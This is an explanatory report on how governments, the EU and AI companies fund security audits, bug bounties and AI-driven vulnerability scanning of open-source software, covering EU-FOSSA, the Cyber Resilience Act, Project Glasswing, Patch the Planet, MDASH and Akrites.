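A government that funds audits might pass unfixed flaws to its intelligence services, for which they are valuable. Some people distrusted the TrueCrypt audit because the auditors were American. The Sovereign Tech Agency answers to a digital ministry rather than an intelligence service. It could remove most of the doubt by having auditors report unfixed flaws only to the maintainers.

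### A fund for the whole European Union

German taxpayers pay for audits that benefit everyone, so other governments can let Germany pay, much as companies let each other pay. A European fund would spread the cost. In 2025 France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were among the founders of the Digital Commons EDIC, a consortium through which European countries can run shared digital projects. The agency is now building on the consortium to pilot an EU Sovereign Tech Fund.

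The pilot is at an early stage. In a survey open until 30 November 2026, the agency asked developers and others to name up to three important projects and explain what threatened them. The Sovereign Tech Agency's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Survey* (2026) says the answers will shape the pilot's design and investment priorities, but that naming a project doesn't count as an application. A survey is a cheap way to find projects that no formula would pick out. But people tend to name software they know, as the TrueCrypt donors did, so they may overlook a compression library like XZ.

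The fund will also have to decide whether to prioritise new European products or the software Europe already depends on. According to the survey, projects from anywhere in the world are eligible if they matter to EU countries and fit the EU's open-source strategy. The European Commission's *The EU Open Source Strategy* emphasises European alternatives to foreign commercial products. A new European office suite would serve that aim better than another audit of an old library whose maintainers live in Canada, even if every European government depends on the library. The survey's scope favours the library, since it covers components on which other software is built and excludes products tied to a single vendor.

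## The European Union: a pilot audit programme and a law on product security

The European Union was paying for open-source audits years before anyone proposed an EU Sovereign Tech Fund. Between 2015 and 2020, the European Commission, the EU's executive, had a budget of about €3.6 million for its Free and Open Source Software Auditing programme (EU-FOSSA). The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, instead makes companies responsible for the security of the digital products they sell, including any open-source code inside, which may give them a reason to pay for audits themselves.

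### The pilot

Felix Reda and Max Andersson, two members of the European Parliament, proposed the programme in 2014 after the discovery of Heartbleed and of Shellshock, a flaw in a program that runs typed commands on most Linux machines. The programme was a "pilot project", which Parliament can fund through the EU's annual budget for up to two years without first passing a law. It received €1 million, and the Commission's informatics department, DIGIT, ran it with consultants.

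DIGIT first made an inventory of the software it managed. The European Commission's *Project-End Report* (2016) counts 46,243 items, of which 8,226 (18%) were open source. The inventory was meant to include Parliament's software, but Parliament could not supply enough data. DIGIT then ranked the open-source programs by number of copies, exposure to users and importance for security.

It also asked the public what to audit. KeePass, a password manager, won 23.1% of the 3,282 votes and the Apache web server 18.7%, according to The Register's *Eurocrats to pore over Apache, KeePass code* (2016). DIGIT compared the votes with its own ranking and chose those two.

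| | Apache | KeePass |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code examined | 61,286 (about 20%) | 84,622 (all) |
| Security checks | 160 | 218 |
| Critical or high findings | 0 | 0 |
| Medium findings | 0 | 5 |
| Low or informational findings | 7 | 9 |

The reviewers did about two thirds of the checks mostly by hand, and those checks uncovered almost 80% of the problems. Reda published a comment from KeePass's developer, Dominik Reichl, who said the audit had led to improvements.

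Apache's developers were less pleased with the review of their code by the Spanish company Everis. *Feedback from The Apache Software Foundation* (van Gulik, 2016) reports that the first draft contained many false alarms and dwelt on obscure build tools, including one for OS/2, an operating system from the 1980s. Apache's volunteers had to help Everis improve the report. Van Gulik argued that such reports can make software less secure, because maintainers who chase false alarms have less time for known problems. He wanted auditors to explain how an attacker could exploit each flaw and, where possible, to supply a tested fix.

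The results were modest for €1 million. That sum would have paid for around fifteen audits at the average price of those OSTIF organised in 2024, although the pilot also had to pay for the inventory and a new review method. The results were modest partly because the public voted for famous programs. The Commission concluded that future selections should consider a project's size, since large communities may already review their own code.

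### Consultants who didn't know open source

The campaign group Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) had followed the project from the start. FSFE (2014) urged the Commission to work closely with the developers of the audited software and to contribute any improvements to their projects. FSFE (2016) still supported the project but complained that the first analysis contained factual errors, relied on poorly conducted interviews and showed little understanding of free software.

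The Commission promised to work closely with Apache and KeePass, which The Register thought would address only a small part of the criticism. It also published news more often, opened a forum and released its documents in shorter parts. In its report on the pilot, the Commission admitted that it had struggled to involve open-source communities, and that its long reports did not suit people who preferred short messages. It suggested that a future project include someone from those communities.

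Despite better communication, consultants' lack of expertise remained a problem. According to the European Commission's *EU-FOSSA 2 WP5 D5.1 Final Report, Lessons Learned, and Outlook for Continuation* (2020), some consultants in the second phase mistook open-source software for unlicensed software. The Commission had hired them through existing framework contracts with general consultancies. For two studies, the consultancies brought in outside experts, but Commission staff often had to explain ideas to the regular consultants, who passed them on to the experts. The report recommends requiring consultancies to show long practical experience with open source. The Sovereign Tech Agency later set a similar requirement in its tender for audits.

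### From code reviews to bounties

Parliament put €1.9 million into the 2017 budget to extend the programme and add bug bounties, according to Reda's *FOSSA and the EU's Cybersecurity legislation*. The approved budget for this second phase, EU-FOSSA 2, eventually came to €2.6 million. The Commission allocated €1.16 million of it to security testing, €514,000 to project management and €476,000 to education and publicity.

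Fifteen bounty programmes covered software such as the media player VLC, the file-transfer program FileZilla and the remote-login program PuTTY. Outsiders submitted 633 reports. The projects accepted 195, or 31%, and 26 of the accepted bugs were of critical or high severity. The Daily Swig's *EU-funded vulnerability disclosure platform paid out more than $220k over 18 months* puts that last figure at 70, possibly because some bugs were later downgraded. One of the bugs had been in PuTTY for 20 years, according to the European Commission's *EU-FOSSA 2* (2020).

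The finders earned €200,870, or about €1,030 per accepted bug. That was only 8% of the money allocated to EU-FOSSA 2.

The Commission had planned to use code reviews as a backup, but it cancelled them because it considered bounties more effective. Its evidence for this was weak. In a six-week trial, bounty hunters had found six bugs in VLC, which the Commission called a great success compared with code reviews. But the pilot's reviewers had examined different programs, including Apache, which may have had fewer bugs to find. Intigriti and Deloitte, which ran some of the bounties, also warned that libraries and specialised protocols attract few bounty hunters. Heartbleed, the flaw that inspired the programme, was in a library's handling of a protocol, so bounties were poorly suited to finding flaws of that kind.

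Neither phase examined OpenSSL, because the Commission avoided software that someone else had recently tested and the Core Infrastructure Initiative had already paid for an audit of OpenSSL. That policy was reasonable, but the Commission could have followed it and still examined other neglected libraries.

Bounties also left the projects with the work of fixing the bugs. Kempf, VLC's lead developer, reports in *VLC 3.0.7 and security* that the programme led to fixes for 33 security issues, two of them of high severity. He thanked the Commission but criticised bounties for paying people only to find flaws, not to fix them. VLC's team therefore gave large bonuses to people who also supplied a fix. Some bug reporters were insulting or tried to collect twice for the same bug.

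The members of Parliament on the steering committee had asked for help with fixes too. The Commission organised three hackathons, where developers met to work on their code together. The founder of Symfony, a toolkit for building websites, said that his team did over two months of work in less than two days. The Commission also paid part of the cost of work on Drupal's system for distributing security fixes.

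### Why EU-FOSSA ended

After two years as a pilot, EU-FOSSA ran for three more as a "preparatory action", the next stage that EU budget rules allow. To continue after that, it needed a legal basis (Reda, 2019). Reda, Andersson and their colleague Marietje Schaake wrote to the Commission in May 2019 to ask for permanent funding. The commissioner responsible, Mariya Gabriel, praised the programme as a model for the Commission's open-source strategy and for a planned cybersecurity centre, but the Commission did not make it permanent.

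In its final report, the Commission called the case for EU-FOSSA's aims "undisputed" and said it needed time to consider how to organise and finance such work. The programme ended because it had no permanent budget.

After EU-FOSSA ended, the Commission continued to pay for bug bounties through ISA², a programme for public administrations, according to Intigriti's *How The European Commission helped secure open source software communities*. In October 2025 the bounty platform YesWeHack (2025) announced a four-year contract with the Commission worth up to €7.68 million, more than twice the combined budget of both phases of EU-FOSSA. Bounties are easier to buy repeatedly than audits because one contract with a platform can cover many programs.

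### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) applies to "products with digital elements", from baby monitors to operating systems. Manufacturers, meaning companies that sell such products in the EU, must design them securely and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. They must also exercise due diligence over the components they build in, including open-source ones. If a manufacturer finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

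Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. The law applies in full from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

The law sets lighter rules for open-source stewards. These are organisations, such as foundations, that give lasting support to open-source projects intended for commercial use. From December 2027 they must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain vulnerabilities and incidents, but the authorities can't fine them. Volunteers who publish code without selling it normally have no duties under it.

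Many of the people affected by the Cyber Resilience Act know little about it. *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a warning from OpenSSF that 66% of open-source practitioners were unprepared for the law's deadline. The Linux Foundation's *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness Report* (2026) surveyed 843 people and found that awareness had stagnated.

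### How an attestation could share the cost

Due diligence could waste a lot of effort if every manufacturer checks the same library separately and sends its maintainer the same questions. The European Union's *Article 25 Security attestation of free and open-source software* (2024) offers a way to avoid this by letting the Commission create voluntary programmes for security attestations. An attestation states that a piece of open-source software meets some or all of the law's security requirements. The software's developers, its users or other third parties may make the assessment, and manufacturers and public bodies could pay for it.

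In the earlier example, a $70,000 audit of a small library would be worth $400 to each of the 1,000 companies that use it, because it would lower their risk of attack. Suppose the law now requires each company to check the library, at a cost of $2,000. If an attestation based on the audit cut that cost to $500, the audit would be worth $1,900 to each company.

| Companies that pay | Share of the audit | Net gain for each payer without the law | Net gain for each payer with the law |
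|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $70,000 | −$69,600 | −$68,100 |
| 37 | $1,892 | −$1,492 | $8 |
| 175 | $400 | $0 | $1,500 |
| 1,000 | $70 | $330 | $1,830 |

To break even, 175 companies would have to share the bill without the law, but only 37 with it. The law would also make them easier to find, because a manufacturer that writes to ask about the library's security identifies itself as a possible customer.

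Companies still have a reason to let others pay under the law. If the attestation is public, the other 963 companies can use it for nothing. A steward could show it only to paying companies, but then the rest would have to repeat the checks, and a small manufacturer might be unable to afford the attestation. *ORC's Joint Statement* (Giacomoni, 2026) presents a compromise from a group of open-source organisations. Basic security information would be free by default, and projects could choose to offer higher levels of attestation. Manufacturers would have a structured way to pay for the projects' security work.

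Unlike CNCF's graduation rule, attestations could also create a steady demand for re-audits. An attestation for last year's version provides little evidence about this year's code, and manufacturers have to keep their products secure for years, so they might pay for one that auditors regularly renew.

### Paperwork and pressure

Whether any of this happens depends on what evidence the Commission accepts. If it accepts a form that a maintainer fills in without an outside check, a manufacturer that only wants a document for its files has no reason to pay for an audit.

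Neag, a policy adviser at OpenSSF, describes a similar US form in *Preserving Open Source Sustainability While Advancing Cybersecurity Compliance*. The US government's cybersecurity agency designed the form for companies that sell software, but some people suggested using it for open-source projects too. Neag writes that signed forms brought no measurable improvement in security and that open-source communities almost universally rejected them.

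He also expects manufacturers to treat attestations as guarantees, although open-source licences generally offer none. A maintainer could refuse to sign, but companies might then avoid the project. If attestations cost money, well-funded projects would look safe and others would look unreliable, whatever the quality of their code. A foundation that hosts a project usually doesn't control the project's technical decisions, so it may be unable to vouch for the result.

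These are strong objections to asking maintainers or stewards to sign declarations. They are weaker against an independent audit, because the auditors sign the findings and the maintainers don't have to promise anything. An audit still takes maintainers' time, so the manufacturers would have to pay for that too.

Neag would rather have projects publish security data that software can produce and read, such as lists of components and notices about known vulnerabilities. Such data costs little to produce and stays current, whereas an attestation may be out of date by the time a manufacturer uses the code. But producing the data doesn't require anyone to read the code, so it would probably not have revealed the flaw in PyPI that let an ordinary member of an organisation invite a new owner. Neag's proposal also relies partly on OpenSSF's own tools, while the Eclipse Foundation, which is developing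 recommendations for attestations, is a steward that might itself receive money for attestations.

### A budget and a duty

EU-FOSSA could pay for audits of any software that Parliament and the Commission considered important, including a free password manager, but only until its money ran out. The Cyber Resilience Act gives manufacturers a reason to pay for scrutiny of the code in their own products, and it has no end date and needs no annual vote. But it gives them no reason to pay for scrutiny of other code, or for more scrutiny than the authorities demand, so a tool that dissidents download directly from its developers would gain nothing.

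The European Commission may combine the two approaches. In 2026 it told its expert group on the law that it was planning an Open Source Maintenance Instrument in the EU's next long-term budget, which is due to begin in 2028. It presented this fund and the attestation programme as ways to support the law. Public money could then pay for important projects that manufacturers overlook.

The attestation programme is still at the planning stage. Slides from a FOSDEM talk in early 2026 listed a study of voluntary attestations as forthcoming, and in April the open-source organisations behind the joint statement were still waiting for details of the rules. The Eclipse Foundation's *Cyber Resilience Attestations* project is working out what an attestation should contain and how to check that it is genuine. The Commission's published timeline for the law runs to December 2027 and includes no date for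 an attestation programme. Manufacturers may therefore have to pay for their own checks first, and those that do will save less by switching to a shared attestation later.

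## AI companies as auditors of open-source code

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each began searching open-source code with their own AI models and sending the results to maintainers. While OSTIF and the European Commission had to pay for every hour of an expert's time, an AI company can run its own model on hundreds of projects at once. Someone still has to check and fix what the model finds.

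### Automated testing before 2026

Google has run OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, since 2016. It later added Big Sleep, an AI tool for finding vulnerabilities that Google DeepMind and Google's Project Zero security team built. Techzine's *Google's AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* reports twenty flaws in FFmpeg, ImageMagick and other widely used programs. Google DeepMind (2025) credits both OSS-Fuzz and Big Sleep with finding unknown flaws in well-tested software. Its newer tool, CodeMender, contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months.

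DARPA, which had once paid for Sardonix, ran a competition called the AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. The systems found 54 of them and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Even with all seven teams' results combined, the systems missed 9 of the planted flaws. The organisers could count these misses because they knew where the flaws were, which nobody does in an ordinary audit. The teams agreed to release their systems as open-source software.

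### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company feared misuse, so it gave access only to organisations it chose. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

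Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in cash. The Apache Software Foundation got $1.5 million of the cash, and Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF together got $2.5 million. The $2.5 million is exactly a fifth of the $12.5 million that five corporate groups had pledged in March, so it may be part of that earlier pledge.

The announcement described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. The flaw must date from about 1999, about three years after OpenBSD's developers began auditing their code file by file. Another flaw had been in FFmpeg, a video program, for 16 years. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. A test reveals such a flaw only if its data happens to trigger it, whereas a reader of the code can work out which data would. The maintainers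 have fixed both flaws.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 2026) reported that the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, mostly in their own software. Mozilla alone fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. In October, the company moved the existing members into a broader programme with three levels of access.

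Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and had covered more than 1,000 by May. In August it set up the Defender Advantage Fund, which offers $35 million in credits to organisations that help maintainers (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). These organisations can use the credits to patch known flaws, automate scanning and patching, or try designs that rule out whole classes of attack. TNW (2026) linked the fund to its own earlier report that patching could not keep pace with Glasswing's discoveries.

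The free OSS Scanner followed in October. It uses Mythos and other Claude models and sends maintainers reports with proposed fixes, according to Gooding's *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (2026).

### Patch the Planet

OpenAI launched Patch the Planet on 22 June 2026 as part of its Daybreak security initiative. Trail of Bits, the firm that audited curl and PyPI, does most of the work. OpenAI supplies the models and gives the projects credits and subscriptions, according to its announcement, *Patch the Planet* (2026), which doesn't disclose what OpenAI pays Trail of Bits.

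The work with OpenAI's models is closer to an ordinary audit than Anthropic's scans are. An engineer asks the maintainers which parts of the code need attention, then spends a week examining those parts with the models. Engineers check every security finding before a maintainer sees it, and they write patches as well as reports.

Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes several ways of using the models. In one, a model searches for a flaw that somebody has already found and fixed in another program. In another, it writes code that feeds identical data to two programs that should behave alike. For example, if one cryptographic library accepts a certificate and another rejects it, at least one of them may have a bug. A model also built a complete set of fuzzing tools for zlib, a compression library, in less than a day, which Trail of Bits estimates would have taken one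 of its experts two to three weeks.

Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* most recently lists 2,055 reported issues in 72 codebases. Engineers or maintainers have written patches for 679 of them, and the projects have merged 472 of those patches into their code. The other 1,376 issues have no patch. The page labels them as confirmed, but a slightly older Trail of Bits tally includes reports that were closed during triage, so some of the 1,376 may not need one.

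The totals also depend on how people count. More than a hundred of the listed issues concern Scapy, a tool for capturing and analysing network traffic. Many are versions of the same problem: an unusual packet stops the capture. Three entries, for example, describe a capture that stops when a message in the TACACS login protocol is too short. These three may be separate bugs, but a human auditor might well have reported them as one finding with several examples.

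### The MDASH pilot

A Microsoft system code-named MDASH divides the search for flaws among several AI agents. Some scan the code, others debate whether a suspected flaw is real, and others try to exploit it, according to InfoQ (2026). Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reports that several of MDASH's builders came from Team Atlanta, which won DARPA's competition.

In November 2026 Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub published the results of a pilot with six open-source projects, including the image editor ImageMagick and Netty, a networking library for Java. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) report that thousands of raw findings became 99 private reports. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than one finding in twenty reached a maintainer.

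商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) reports that a Microsoft model scanned open-source code for flaws and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed the remaining flaws by hand and worked out how to fix them, spending about two days on each project. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached users in a new release.

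### From scan to fix

All three programmes follow roughly the same steps. A flaw that Trail of Bits reported in aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, shows what each step involves.

1. **Scan.** A model reads or tests the code and suggests possible flaws. Programs that use aiohttp can set a maximum size for incoming messages, but the library checked the size only after it had stored the whole message. An attacker could send an enormous message and fill the computer's memory.
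2. **Duplicate removal.** Software compares the suspected flaw with earlier reports, including those that describe the same lines of code in different words.
3. **Human check.** An engineer reproduces the flaw, decides whether the project is meant to withstand such an attack, and corrects the severity grade.
4. **Private report.** The maintainers receive an explanation and a way to reproduce the flaw, and sometimes a proposed patch.
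5. **Patch.** The maintainers write a fix or review the one they were offered, test it, merge it and release a new version.

Aiohttp's maintainers wrote and merged fixes for eight issues within hours. Few projects can respond that quickly. The table shows how many findings each programme has at the main stages.

| | Anthropic's scans | Patch the Planet | MDASH pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of figures | 2 November 2026 | Latest count | 15 November 2026 |
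| Raw findings | 37,966 | Not published | Thousands |
| Reports to maintainers | 5,087 | 2,055 | 99 |
| Fixes | 629 | 472 | 55 |
| Share of reports fixed | 12% | 23% | 56% |
| Projects | 680 | 72 | 6 |
| Fixes per project | 0.9 | 6.6 | 9.2 |

Patch the Planet and MDASH, in which engineers spend days on each project, get far more fixes per project than Anthropic's scans do. However, the programmes count fixes differently. Anthropic (2026) describes its 629 as fixes that maintainers have released. If only released fixes counted, the MDASH figure would be 14 of 99, or 14%, only slightly above Anthropic's 12%. MDASH's reports are also newer, so maintainers have had less time to act on them.

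Trail of Bits considers duplicate removal the easiest of these problems to solve, but at this scale somebody still has to do it before the reports go out. Anthropic's total of reported flaws fell between October and November, mainly because many of the findings it had sent to maintainers turned out to duplicate its other findings, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

Few of the Anthropic findings reviewed so far were false alarms. Six outside security firms have checked 6,376 and confirmed 94% as real bugs. That figure includes bugs already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, so the share useful to maintainers must be lower. The model's severity ratings are less reliable. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical, and had confirmed 91% as real but only 62% as high or critical.

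Trail of Bits similarly found that models without guidance rated everything critical. A written threat model or security policy from the project helped a great deal, because it specified which attacks the software was supposed to resist. Maintainers therefore have a good reason to write one, even if they never commission an audit.

Anthropic sent 3,225 findings, nearly two thirds of its reports, directly to maintainers without the outside review, and warns that these may include false positives. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, but Anthropic doesn't say how many. Direct reports reach maintainers sooner but leave them to do the checking.

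### The company's choices

AI companies started these programmes after seeing what their models could do, and they fund them largely with credits for those models. Each company decides who gets help. Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners by how much damage an attack on them could do, which is a direct but rough measure of criticality. Maintainers can apply to Patch the Planet, and Microsoft and GitHub chose the six projects in their pilot from those GitHub already funds. None of these methods is sure to find a neglected library like XZ, though Anthropic's scans have a better chance than most because they cover so many projects.

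The reviewers are independent of the projects but not of the AI companies. Anthropic engaged the six firms whose verdicts are used to measure its model's accuracy, and Microsoft's own researchers checked MDASH's findings. An AI company benefits commercially when its model finds many serious flaws. Ordinary auditors also like to have findings to report, but they don't usually sell the tool that produced them.

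The companies publish something different from an audit report. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of 7,349 entries. For each finding, it publishes a hash, a short code computed from the description that would change if anyone altered the text, and keeps the description secret until it is safe to release. Anyone can then recompute the hash to check that Anthropic hasn't rewritten the description. This protects against a company later exaggerating what its model found.

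But the ledger lists only flaws, so users of a particular library can't learn from it which parts of which version the model examined and found nothing wrong with. An audit report at least states its scope. Cowan wanted Sardonix to record clean results too, and an AI company could do this more easily than his volunteers could, since its computers can log every file they scan.

Maintainers remain responsible for fixes in all three programmes. Trail of Bits writes many of the patches, and the other programmes suggest fixes, but none of the three offers maintainers wages for reviewing them. As for re-audits, Patch the Planet offers each project one week. Anthropic says it intends to continue scanning open-source code "for some time" and will scan any open-source package that it starts to use itself. Neither plan commits it to return to a given project after the code has changed.

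### Scale, repetition and old flaws

Anthropic has reported flaws to 680 projects, while OSTIF's auditors directly reviewed 49 in 2025. An audit usually gives each project more attention, so these counts overstate Anthropic's work relative to OSTIF's. Even so, no organisation that relies on people alone could have searched so much code in a year.

These models also find flaws that earlier reviewers missed. OpenSSL once depended on a few overworked people, and its neglect led to the first industry fund. It has since had paid audits and years of fuzzing. In January 2026 it announced twelve new vulnerabilities, all found by an AI system from the company AISLE. Schneier's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* includes AISLE's account. AISLE was also credited with 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities catalogued under 2025. Some of the faulty code may be newer than the audits.

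One maintainer in Patch the Planet wrote that the project had been audited a year earlier and had since received countless AI-generated reports. The engineers still found nine new vulnerabilities in four days. Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish, so the published comments are not a fair sample. But this case gives reason to doubt that a past audit or AI scan proves that no serious flaws remain.

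Because code keeps changing after an audit, being able to repeat audits cheaply may matter most in the long run. OpenAI's researchers reported five exploitable flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Three had been in the code for only days when the researchers found them and Google fixed them. Scanning every change, which no funder of human audits has been able to afford, could let a project catch many flaws before they reach users.

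### Dependence on the companies

A maintainer who relies on such a scan depends on a company that can raise the price, restrict access or stop offering it. Even Mozilla, which has long supported open source, stopped taking applications to its audit fund. Anthropic's credits cover "substantial usage" of Mythos Preview during a research period, after which the company planned to charge participants $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) of input and $125 per million tokens of output.

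Competition reduces this risk. At least four large companies now offer AI security tools, and Anthropic expected in June that many others would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. It also acknowledges that widely available models can already find many flaws. The systems from DARPA's competition are open source, although they need a language model to run. A project that loses one sponsor could probably find another tool, but it might not find another team of engineers to check the results.

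Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might be best placed to run this work in the medium term. Such a body could choose projects by how critical they are, compare several companies' models on the same code, and publish what each one missed. It could also hold the findings. A private company that knows about thousands of unfixed flaws is an attractive target for thieves. Anthropic has also discussed its model's offensive abilities with US officials, though there is no sign that it tells them about unfixed flaws.

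### Credits and wages

Anthropic's two largest offers come to $135 million in credits, compared with $4 million in cash. The cash would pay for about 60 audits at the average price of those OSTIF organised in 2024, but the credits can't pay for any unless an audit firm wants to use Claude. The credits also cost Anthropic less than their face value if it can run Claude for less than it charges. Other companies make similar offers. For example, a GitHub fund gives each project $10,000 in cash and $100,000 in credits for Microsoft's cloud service, according to GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*.

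Maintainers' main shortage is time. Gascón (2026) writes in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of the security triage and patching for JavaScript software. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects and registers their vulnerabilities, followed curl's example and stopped all its security work from 17 September to 6 October 2026 to let people rest. No emergency came up during the break. The foundation published 34 CVEs that September, more than in any earlier month, despite working for little more than half the month. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* that a Linux Foundation survey found burnout is now the top concern of maintainers of large projects.

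Credits are still useful to a project that has people to use them. A resident engineer paid by Alpha-Omega can check more reports with a good model than without one, and Anthropic's credit fund is primarily for patching flaws, not finding more. But credits don't give a maintainer with a day job more free time. If a company wants volunteers to handle what its model finds, it should budget for their time as well as its own computing.

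### More flaws than anyone can fix

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design patches. By May the company had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, and maintainers had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, since most reports were less than 90 days old. By November maintainers had patched 12% of all reported flaws. The two percentages cover different severities, new reports had kept arriving, and Anthropic misses some unannounced fixes. But the totals don't show the improvement it expected.

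The delay doesn't come mainly from the difficulty of the patches. Companies that used Anthropic's commercial scanning product on their own code could tell their employees to fix the vulnerabilities, and they patched over 2,100 in the product's first three weeks. For open-source code, the outside firms are also a bottleneck. They have confirmed 6,009 findings, of which only 1,862 have gone to maintainers as reviewed reports. Some of the rest are duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says many are real flaws it hasn't had the capacity to report.

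Finding flaws faster than people can fix them can still help a project. If maintainers can fix ten flaws a month and receive fifty reports, the queue grows by forty a month, but they can choose the ten worst flaws instead of fixing whichever ten they happened to hear about. This requires accurate severity grades, which the models are weak at producing, so money spent on checking grades may do more good than money spent on further scans.

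The urgency of the rest of the queue depends on what attackers can find. If they have equally good models, they will find many of the same flaws, and a maintainer is better off knowing. If they don't, a flaw unnoticed for 20 years might have stayed hidden for a few more, and a leaked report would do more harm than not reporting it. Anthropic built Glasswing on the expectation that attackers would soon catch up. The spread of capable models in 2026 makes that the safer assumption, which strengthens the case for searching now and for paying people to fix the flaws found.

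## Akrites and Gold Eagle: who receives the findings

Banks, security firms and independent researchers now scan open-source code with AI models too. Many run the same models on the same popular libraries, so they often find the same flaws. Akrites, which the Linux Foundation announced in June 2026, and Gold Eagle, which the White House announced in July, offer to act as intermediaries between these groups and the maintainers. Both collect findings, remove duplicates and try to get flaws fixed before attackers use them, but neither commissions audits.

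### Five reports of one flaw

In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said that the kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable". Different researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same vulnerabilities, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). OpenSSL's team said in August that monthly reports and enquiries to its security inbox had risen from about nine to about 70.

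Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief security architect, told Poireault that since spring 2026 many more of the reports have described real flaws. Duplicate reports of real flaws can take longer to deal with than bogus reports. Two people may describe the same flaw in different words and propose different patches, so a maintainer has to understand both reports to see that they match.

Duplicate findings also make leaks more likely, because every finder knows about a flaw that nobody has fixed. If each of five finders independently has a 2% chance of leaking it before the fix, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%. With twenty finders it is 33%. When finders report to a central body, they still know about the flaw, and the body's staff now know too. Central reporting therefore reduces the risk only if it gets the flaw fixed sooner or keeps others from learning of it.

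### Akrites

The Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites on 25 June with nineteen founding members, counting Microsoft and GitHub as one. The members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon Web Services, security firms, two banks and two telecoms companies. The Rust Foundation is the only member that exists to support an open-source project.

Alpha-Omega provides seed funding, though the announcement gives no amount. Members also pay fees and lend one to ten engineers each, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*. The nineteen founders would supply 19 to 190 engineers in total. Even 19 would be substantial if they work full-time, since Alpha-Omega pays for 26 resident engineers. The engineers on loan may help maintainers more than another offer of AI credits.

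The engineers are meant to form a shared response team and use a single process for coordinated disclosure, so that maintainers deal with one partner instead of dozens of companies. Other projects have similar aims. SecurityWeek's *Linux Foundation Unveils New Open Source Security Project Akrites* pointed out that Chainguard had announced its coalition Athena less than two weeks earlier, with many of the same members. IBM and Red Hat had launched Lightwell in May.

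Akrites began receiving reports before its main platform was ready. Robinson, who is also its chief technology officer, told Infosecurity Magazine in August that he already had thousands of reports and that an estimated 30% were duplicates. His team had a first draft of its tools, and experts from member companies were about to audit them. He expected the platform to start taking automated reports in September. Akrites doesn't appear to have announced since then that the platform is running.

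Removing duplicates will help less than one might expect from Torvalds' complaint. If 30% of OpenSSL's 70 monthly messages were duplicates, removing them would leave 49, still more than five times the old monthly number. Akrites would help more by checking the remaining messages and writing patches.

### From report to public notice

Suppose five companies scan an image library, and each finds that a malformed picture makes the library write outside its own memory. All five report the flaw to Akrites instead of the library's two maintainers. Software groups the duplicates and the response team confirms the flaw, as in the AI companies' own programmes.

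Francis Perron, who directs the team, writes in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (2026) that by default it has a patch ready before it discloses a flaw to anyone. The team plans to report flaws through each project's existing security channel and to involve maintainers early in developing the fix. Maintainers can review the patch and ask for changes, since the Linux Foundation promises that fixes will go into the original project "on maintainers' terms".

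Linux distributions, which package the library for their users, also need time to prepare, so they receive advance notice through a private mailing list known as the distros list. Openwall's statistics for the list show 44 reports under embargo (a temporary agreement to keep quiet) from January to July 2025. The embargoes lasted seven days on average and never much more than 20. When the embargo on the image library ends, its maintainers and the distributions release their fixed versions, and the notice becomes public.

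Attackers can read a published patch, and AI can help them work out from it how to attack computers that don't have it yet. The open letter from Akrites' founders, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, therefore promises to measure success by how widely people install patches. This is a better measure than the number of patches published. But open-source projects seldom know who uses their code, so Akrites may be able to count installations only at its members and other organisations that cooperate.

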